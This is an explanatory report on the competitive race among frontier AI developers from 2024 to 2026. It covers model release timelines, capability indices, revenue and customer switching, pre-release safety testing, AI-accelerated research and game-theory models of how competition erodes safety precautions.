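# The race to release frontier AI models and its effect on safety practice, from Llama 3 and GPT-5 to the end of 2026

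## What did OpenAI and Meta plan to release, and what came of the plans?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text from a very large set of examples and can then answer questions, write software or operate other programs. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are known as frontier developers. They compete for customers, researchers and capital. Within legal limits, they also decide how long to test a model before anyone outside the company can use it. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how much the competition harms this testing. This account begins in the spring of 2024, when two developers announced their next models within days of each other.

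At a Meta event in London on 9 April 2024, Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, said Meta hoped to begin releasing Llama 3 "within the next month, actually less" (Techzine, *Llama 3 available in a few weeks*). The same week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's next model, which it expected to be called GPT-5, was coming "soon". The opening of that report, which the technology and security news site OODA Loop reproduced, described both models as capable of reasoning and planning and treated those abilities as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Business Insider's *OpenAI and Meta are on the verge of releasing AI models* (2024) defines AGI, at its simplest, as a system that performs at or above human level on a wide range of tasks.

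The executives promised less than the headlines suggested. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that the next GPT would show progress on "hard problems" such as reasoning, but added that the industry was only starting to scratch the surface. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said that her company was "hard at work in figuring out how" to get models to reason, plan and have memory, which describes a research problem more than a feature of Llama 3. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sceptical. According to BTW Media, he told the London audience that existing systems produce one word after another without planning, and that a better system would search over possible answers, plan a sequence of actions and model the consequences.

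Digital Watch's *New OpenAI and Meta AI models close to human-like reasoning* attributed those reasoning abilities to the models about to be released. But The Decoder's *Meta's open source GPT-4 competitor Llama 3 is coming soon* (2024), covering the same event, reports LeCun saying that this kind of progress would take a scientific breakthrough. The second account is more consistent with the rest of his remarks. Someone who read only the summaries could easily have concluded that machines able to reason were weeks away.

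### From training to release

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's research paper on the family, divides model development into two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next word across a large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to reduce the errors. According to Meta's launch announcement (2024), the company pre-trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and used two clusters of 24,000 graphics processors each. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and to answer as people prefer. Meta did this partly with worked examples and partly with rankings, in which annotators compared answers and further training made the preferred kind more likely. Training on rankings also improved reasoning. The model sometimes generated a correct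 line of reasoning on a hard question but failed to select it, and this training made it select the correct one more often. This is a limited form of the search over answers that LeCun had in mind.

Meta developed scaling laws, which describe how test scores rise with the size of a model and the amount of training, and used them to predict how its largest models would perform on key tasks before it trained them. In April 2024 it also published scores from an unfinished Llama 3 model with more than 400 billion parameters. This gave rivals a rough idea of the model's abilities three months before anyone outside Meta could use it.

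Pre-release evaluation covers the tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards that a developer runs before release. Part of it is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from the model. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes one such round. More than 70 outside experts took part, and OpenAI tested the model both with and without its safety measures, using special training and prompts to bring out abilities that ordinary use might miss. The company then graded GPT-4o in four areas:

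- cybersecurity: low
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats: low
- persuasion: medium
- model autonomy: low

The highest grade in any area sets the overall grade, so GPT-4o's overall grade was medium. OpenAI's rule at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if its grade was medium or below with safeguards in place.

The rule belonged to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an example of a safety framework, which is a developer's written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers describe a model's evaluations and safeguards in a system card, or model card, which they do not always publish when they release the model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with a one-page table of grades and described the system card as forthcoming. Four months later, it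 launched o1-preview with a system card and had also given the American and British AI Safety Institutes, two government testing bodies, early access to a research version, as OpenAI (2024) reported.

A company whose model passes the tests can still keep it for its own staff (internal deployment) or put off the decision to release it. On the day the first Llama 3 models came out, Meta had not yet decided whether or how to release the largest one and said it would decide after safety testing. *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model* (Goldman, 2024) originally reported that Meta had already settled on open release, but Fortune later corrected the article.

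A developer that does go ahead can release a model in several ways. With a closed model, outsiders send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the model. The developer can open access to everyone at once or stage the release, starting with a few trusted users and then widening access, so that problems show while few people are exposed. OpenAI staged GPT-4o by feature as well as by user. It released text and images first, planned to offer the new voice mode weeks later as an early test for paying subscribers, and planned to start audio and video for developers with a small group of partners.

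A model has open weights when the company that trained it publishes its parameters for anyone to download. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), developers can retrain the model on their own data and run it on their own machines, even a laptop, without sharing anything with Meta. In Goldman's reading, Meta hoped to control the platform that others build on.

### The plans against the outcome

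All but two of the dates below come from the companies' own announcements. *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025) gives the date for o3 and o4-mini, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) gives the date for GPT-6 Astra. The last column shows the time since the London event.

| Date | Developer | What came out | Time since 9 April 2024 |
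|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2024 | Meta | Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters; open weights | 9 days |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o; closed, staged | 5 weeks |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters; open weights | 15 weeks |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models; closed, for paying users | 5 months |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick; open weights | 12 months |
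| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, further reasoning models | 12 months |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5; closed, open to all ChatGPT users | 16 months |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark; closed | 24 months |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra; closed, staged | 29 months |

Meta kept to its schedule in 2024. It released the small models nine days after Clegg spoke and the large one in July, within the summer window that The Decoder had reported, citing The Information, a technology news outlet. The same early report said the largest model would have about 140 billion parameters and be able to generate images, but the released model had 405 billion, and at its launch Meta still listed kinds of input and output other than text as something to explore.

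Meta announced three models of the next generation in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) but released only two. The third, Behemoth, had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Nine months later, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical paper with almost the same title, still described Behemoth only as a preview. Meta had, however, used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, one of the two released models, by training Maverick to reproduce Behemoth's outputs. Meta credited this method with a substantial gain in quality.

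Meta then dropped the Llama name for its flagship. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) called the new model the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that the company had kept the model closed, departing from its earlier open-source strategy.

GPT-5 seems to have been long delayed. The Conversation told readers in 2024 to expect it before the end of that summer, but it came out about sixteen months after the Financial Times had called it imminent. Fortune (2025) described it as "long-awaited" and as an attempt to win back a lead that OpenAI was struggling to hold. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the reasoning models in the table, and GPT-4.5, which Meta was comparing with Behemoth by April 2025.

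How late OpenAI was depends on how one reads its promise. Lightcap had said the next generation would be better at reasoning, while the name GPT-5 was the newspaper's expectation. If the promise was better reasoning, OpenAI delivered it in five months with the o1 models, which spend more time working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI trained them to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 13 per cent of the problems and the reasoning model 83 per cent. OpenAI gave the second figure when describing an update still in development, so it probably overstates what users received that September, but the difference is still large for two models announced four months apart.

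### Why version numbers mislead

A developer can name a model after seeing how training turned out and what rivals have released, and no standard sets how much improvement a whole number represents. OpenAI said that o1 represented "a new level of AI capability" and therefore reset the counter to 1, which gave one of its bigger advances the lowest number in its catalogue. GPT-4o kept the 4 because it only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code; it mostly improved speed, price and the handling of sound and images. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) presented GPT-5 as a model that "unites and exceeds" the earlier lines, including 4o and the o-series, so some of the capabilities it combined had already been on sale for almost a year. Meta's numbering is no more regular, since "Llama 3" covered models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

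The size of each step is clearer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. The index uses results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) to estimate jointly how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Its zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8, the full version of o1, from December 2024, at 142.3, and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167. The values shift by a few tenths between editions.

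By these figures, o1 had already closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, a smaller gain than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it came after thirteen months rather than twenty-nine. Counting only whole-number releases misses the progress OpenAI made between March 2023 and August 2025 and makes GPT-5 look like a sudden jump.

The index's reliability depends on the tests that go into it, and developers have a strong incentive to score well on tests. Meta advertised a high score for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, but the score belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version". Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test material, which a Meta executive denied (Fortune, 2026). The index also does not measure safety. Two models with the same score may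 differ widely in how easily a user can get around their safeguards. On one of OpenAI's hardest tests of resistance to such attempts, GPT-4o scored 22 out of 100 and o1-preview scored 84.

Talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has continued beyond the models that prompted it. Axios reported that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left it to users to decide whether this model met the definition.

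By early December 2026, OpenAI and Meta were no longer in similar positions, as they had been in April 2024. OpenAI had updated its GPT-5 launch page to direct readers to GPT-6 as its latest model. It had placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own framework, then released it first to a limited set of organisations and later to paying users, according to the wording quoted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). Meta was trying to catch up. Its Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, trailed the Anthropic and OpenAI flagships on one coding measure, according to Fortune. By early December, OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, and Anthropic had delayed a training run.

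## What does a developer gain by releasing first?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using Epoch's data, that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, that the lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

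A company can stay in front for longer than any one of its models, because it can replace its own leading model with a better one. The website Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one company to another. Epoch's 17 changes came in a shorter period, so several of them were probably companies overtaking their own models.

Leads may also have narrowed. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong cites an estimate that the top model's lead over its competitors has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent. He argues that if the estimate is right, the winner no longer takes the whole market. Releasing first should then be worth less than it was in 2023. How much it is still worth depends largely on how fast customers switch models.

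### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of this comes from customers who pay for each use of a model, so Anthropic loses revenue as soon as a customer moves a task to a rival's model.

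More recent comparisons use run rates, which are unaudited and scale revenue from a short recent period up to a full year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Anthropic's run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion in July, up from more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, cites estimates by the broker GF Securities of about $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October and $89 billion for December. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) gives Anthropic's unaudited third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion over a year, which is roughly consistent with the July figure.

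New models earn most of this money. Yeni Şafak's article on the prospectus, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. New models also let a developer keep its prices up while older ones get cheaper. The article cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

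The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence for the benefit of releasing first than it seems. Many of those customers were presumably upgrading from an older Claude model, and might have kept using it for another two months if Anthropic had released the new one later. A better test is what customers do when a rival moves ahead.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within about two weeks, The Straits Times reported, Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, compared with about 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, users spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time in more than two and a half years. The Ramp figures cover only one model from each company, so they do not give market shares. OpenRouter's customers can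 also switch suppliers more easily than most, because they reach every supplier through the same service.

Anthropic's growth slowed from about 145 per cent in the second quarter to about 45 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and mentions claims that seasonal effects also slowed growth. Astra can account for only part of the slowdown, because it was on sale for just the last four weeks of the third quarter.

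Large firms switch models more slowly. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their systems for testing and shipping software that they will not drop it for a better rival model. PitchBook puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months, far longer than Epoch's count suggests, and says switching costs do not fade in the same way. If leads really last seven weeks, switching costs matter even more, because a developer has to keep its customers through many changes at the top. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes describes the resulting strategy as winning business customers quickly, spreading into more of their work, and becoming hard to remove.

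A customer won early can also spend more over time. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that this means a group of customers that spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. But these customers can still leave. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters' sources said that Meta, one of the largest, wants to use Anthropic's models less as it builds its own.

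### What a six-week delay costs

An example shows why the speed of switching matters. Suppose developer A can release a model today, and developer B will release a better one in seven weeks, whatever A does. A would lead for seven weeks if it released today, but for only one if it waited six weeks. The dollar amounts below are invented and ignore the cost of running the models.

| How customers behave | Cost to A by the end of week 7 | Eventual cost to A |
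|---|---|---|
| Spending of $100 million a week goes at once to whoever leads | $600 million | $600 million |
| B starts with that $100 million a week, and 5% of whatever is still with the trailing developer moves to the leader each week | $122 million | $600 million |
| Each week, new customers who will spend $5 million a week choose the leader and stay for two years | $135 million | $3.1 billion |

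In the first case, A loses six sevenths of what the lead would have brought in. In the second, A loses little at first, because few customers would have moved within seven weeks anyway. But those who did move would have been just as slow to go back to B, so A also loses some spending that it would have kept long after the lead ended. Slow switching spreads the loss over a longer period, with about $550 million of it arriving within a year, but doesn't reduce the total.

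The third case is the most expensive because the customers are choosing for the first time. Six weekly groups of new customers choose B and stay, and each group is worth $520 million over two years. There are many such buyers when the number of large customers grows more than tenfold in a year, as Anthropic's did. Switching costs help a late developer keep its existing customers but make it harder to win over the ones it missed.

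All of this assumes that B's launch date is fixed. If B also waits, or launches seven weeks after A whenever A launches, A keeps its full lead and only postpones its income. If B is ready in five weeks, A never leads. Seven weeks is also a median, so about half the models on Epoch's list led for less time.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay shortens any lead by six weeks only if Anthropic cannot make up the time later in development.

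### Investors and staff

Leading models help a developer raise the large sums it needs long before revenue arrives. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That $70.7 billion roughly equals a year of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. Some of the contracts depend on suppliers delivering capacity or allow Anthropic to withdraw, but the company still has to keep attracting customers to use the computing it has booked.

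Anthropic said it raised $65 billion from private investors in the spring at a valuation of $965 billion. On 19 November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day but had fallen just below the offer price by 25 November.

The investors who spoke to Reuters in September disagreed about how much a rival's lead should matter. Some were reconsidering Anthropic's position after Astra. Others thought Anthropic's head start with large companies was too big for one model to threaten, and expected the lead to keep changing hands. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, investors were valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* links that fall to financial details the company had disclosed to investors.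 Fears about debt and spending were also pulling down AI shares in general, so Astra's effect on the valuation would be hard to isolate.

Better recruitment is the least well documented of these rewards. A developer with the best model can offer researchers the best tools and perhaps shares that rise in value. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold nearly $2 billion of their shares in its public offering. But being at the frontier also drives some people away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. One former employee, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

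### Using a model to build the next one

A developer can use a new model for its own research before any customer sees it. The model writes code, runs experiments and checks results, which helps the developer build a successor sooner, and that successor does the same work better. The extreme form of this loop is called recursive self-improvement. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, achieving recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

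The best outside evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied Anthropic using the company's training and computing data, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. In its report, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

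The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power spent on training) had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is working at about twice its old pace, and would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

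Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's chat system. Those who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Researchers told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

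METR listed several reasons for doubting its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. But the pace could also rise further as AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders have little evidence to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

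The research benefit does not depend on release. Anthropic finished training three of the models METR studied between July and October 2026 and was using them internally while customers had older ones. An earlier estimate, in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of newer internal models. A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales but can keep the research benefit, while one that delays training loses some of both.

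Amodei has proposed a rule that would delay this internal benefit. Nolan reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, the trial exempts work on alignment and security, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

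### What a launch does to rivals

An announcement can affect a market before anyone has used the model. Customers may put off signing with a competitor, investors may revise their view of who is ahead, and a rival may bring its own launch forward. But most customers who pay by use have little reason to wait, because they can use today's best model and switch later. A firm about to build a product around one supplier has more to lose from choosing too early.

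Counter-launches are easier to observe, although two releases close together are weak evidence that one prompted the other. For one launch in autumn 2026, there is unusually direct evidence of the motive. On 19 September, three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later, ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic declined to comment and the sources were anonymous, but they described the motive before the launch, so nobody had to infer it from the dates. One of them also said that the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision.

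Google's chatbot Bard was a fairly clear reaction to an earlier release, OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the company announced Bard the following February. GPT-5.2 is a less clear case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same phrase with his staff at the start of December 2025, after Google had released Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Ten days is too short to train and test a frontier model, so most of GPT-5.2 must already have existed, though the alarm may have changed the launch date and what people worked on.

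On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The shared date alone cannot show that either company was responding to the other, because companies that release models this often will sometimes launch on the same day. If two developers each picked a random weekday once every seven weeks, any given launch would have a one in 35 chance of matching the other's, and the chance of at least one match in a year would be about one in five. Tech Trenches similarly links Anthropic's launch of two models on 9 November to its share sale ten days later, but with new models arriving so often, one was likely to appear near the sale in any case.

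### What a developer gains by waiting

Some customers who reward speed can also punish a mistake. Rolfes lists keeping users' trust in a model's accuracy among the main hurdles for AI companies, and clients without long contracts can leave after a serious incident as easily as after a rival's launch. Reuters describes Anthropic's safety-first identity as what distinguishes it from competitors, but how much business that identity brings in is less certain. A good deal of spending moved towards Astra within weeks of its release, which suggests that many buyers put performance first.

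A harmful release can also bring lawsuits. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that people could misuse its models for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The company cited recent security incidents as an example of what autonomous systems can do. It also said that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accept fewer limits.

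Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some room to accept that cost. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. The founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them to demand faster releases, though the founders could also use that control to speed up releases themselves.

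It is hard for a developer to keep a reputation for safety while racing to release models. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, Nolan reports. Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because public worry about AI safety made it a bad time.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day it announced the training delay, but this does not show that investors thought the delay was harmless. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy, which could have offset a fall caused by the delay. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also points to speculation about strong November revenue. *Anthropic-Aktie* mentions the idea that a careful company may fare better with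 regulators, but presents it as an interpretation without proof.

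## Why would a developer that fears disaster still cut safety work?

The rewards of an early release explain why a developer would hurry, but not why managers who warn of an AI catastrophe would spend less on preventing one that would ruin them along with everyone else. Much of the later theory starts from the answer in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the precipice* uses a small mathematical model to show that a team can give full weight to its fear of disaster and still cut its precautions because a rival might otherwise win.

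### The leader and the runner-up

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

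A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if a rival won would have a high e even if the two were on friendly terms.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can stand aside, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. It can also win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth just under s − Δ. Undercutting therefore pays when

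s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety once Δ reaches e. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the algebra. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same formula and the payoffs from which the steps above follow.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
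|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or less | 1 | 0% |

When Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would be undercut, because the runner-up would get 0.3 by standing aside but almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4 and winning. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up gets 0.2 by standing aside and slightly less by undercutting, so it has no reason to undercut.

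Both teams end up worse off than they could be. If the runner-up could make a binding promise to stand aside, the leader would choose complete safety, which would raise the leader's expected value from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. Without such a promise, the leader accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster, even though it wants to avoid one as much as anyone.

### More teams and more information

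Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ lowers the risk because differences in capability then matter more than skimping on precautions. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 2.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
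| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The formula for known capabilities is easy to check when µ is less than e. The leader's safety is then always Δ/e, and the gap between the top two of n teams averages µ/(n + 1). The average risk is therefore 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), which matches the report's formula.

Extra teams add to the danger because they tend to shrink the gap between the top two. But when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. For example, when µ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

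Teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, because no team can tell that a rival is close behind. When enmity and µ are both low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, but this order can be reversed in other cases.

Frontier developers know a good deal about each other because they can use rivals' released models and look up benchmark scores, although they cannot see what a rival is testing internally. Leads on Epoch's index have been short, which suggests a small Δ. But nobody has measured Δ or e for a real company, so the model cannot give the actual risk. The model also assumes that all teams choose once, at the same time, whereas in some later models rivals can slow down over time.

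### Dividing an industry among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among competing firms, whereas Armstrong and colleagues add teams without considering where their resources come from. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In this model, dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

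They also identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that size, even the firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose from it, yet firms still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

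The same threshold matters for policies that ration computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but when there are many, it raises the risk. A government that restricted computing power without reducing the number of developers might therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many there were.

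Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each developer keeps its own computing power when another joins, and reaches a more qualified result. If the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same, each developer still races harder as more join. If every newcomer adds a hazard of its own, each developer may slow down, although the total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated. The claim that more competitors mean more danger is therefore better supported than the claim that each competitor becomes more reckless.

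### The prize and the shared harm

A developer could go too fast because it wants the prize for arriving first or because it ignores the harm its haste could do to others. Gan separates these causes in a simulation of three developers that runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three.

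| What the developers respond to | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and the danger to their own company only | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and all the danger their own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and the danger to their own company only | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule that maximises their joint value | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75 per cent in the top row is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison between rows is more useful than the percentages. When developers ignore the danger to others but get no prize for speed, the result is close to that under the common rule. The prize does far more damage when developers also ignore that danger.

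The gap between racing and the common rule has two causes, the prize and ignoring the danger to others, and the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but its average share over both orders is 65 per cent. These figures assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 per cent, the prize's average share falls to 44 per cent, and ignoring the danger to others becomes the larger cause.

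This can happen even if the winner does not take everything. In Gan's main case, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. But Gan set how decisive the contest was so that racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research. The simulation therefore shows how decisive a contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether the real one is that decisive. When the contest is half as decisive, the simulated chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent.

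The real prize may be smaller than in models of the race. The lead changes hands often, and large customers are slow to switch, so a company can lose first place without losing its business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a company entering a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also suggest that AI development may be a race to stay ahead, with no finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mostly about rivalry between powerful nations, questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

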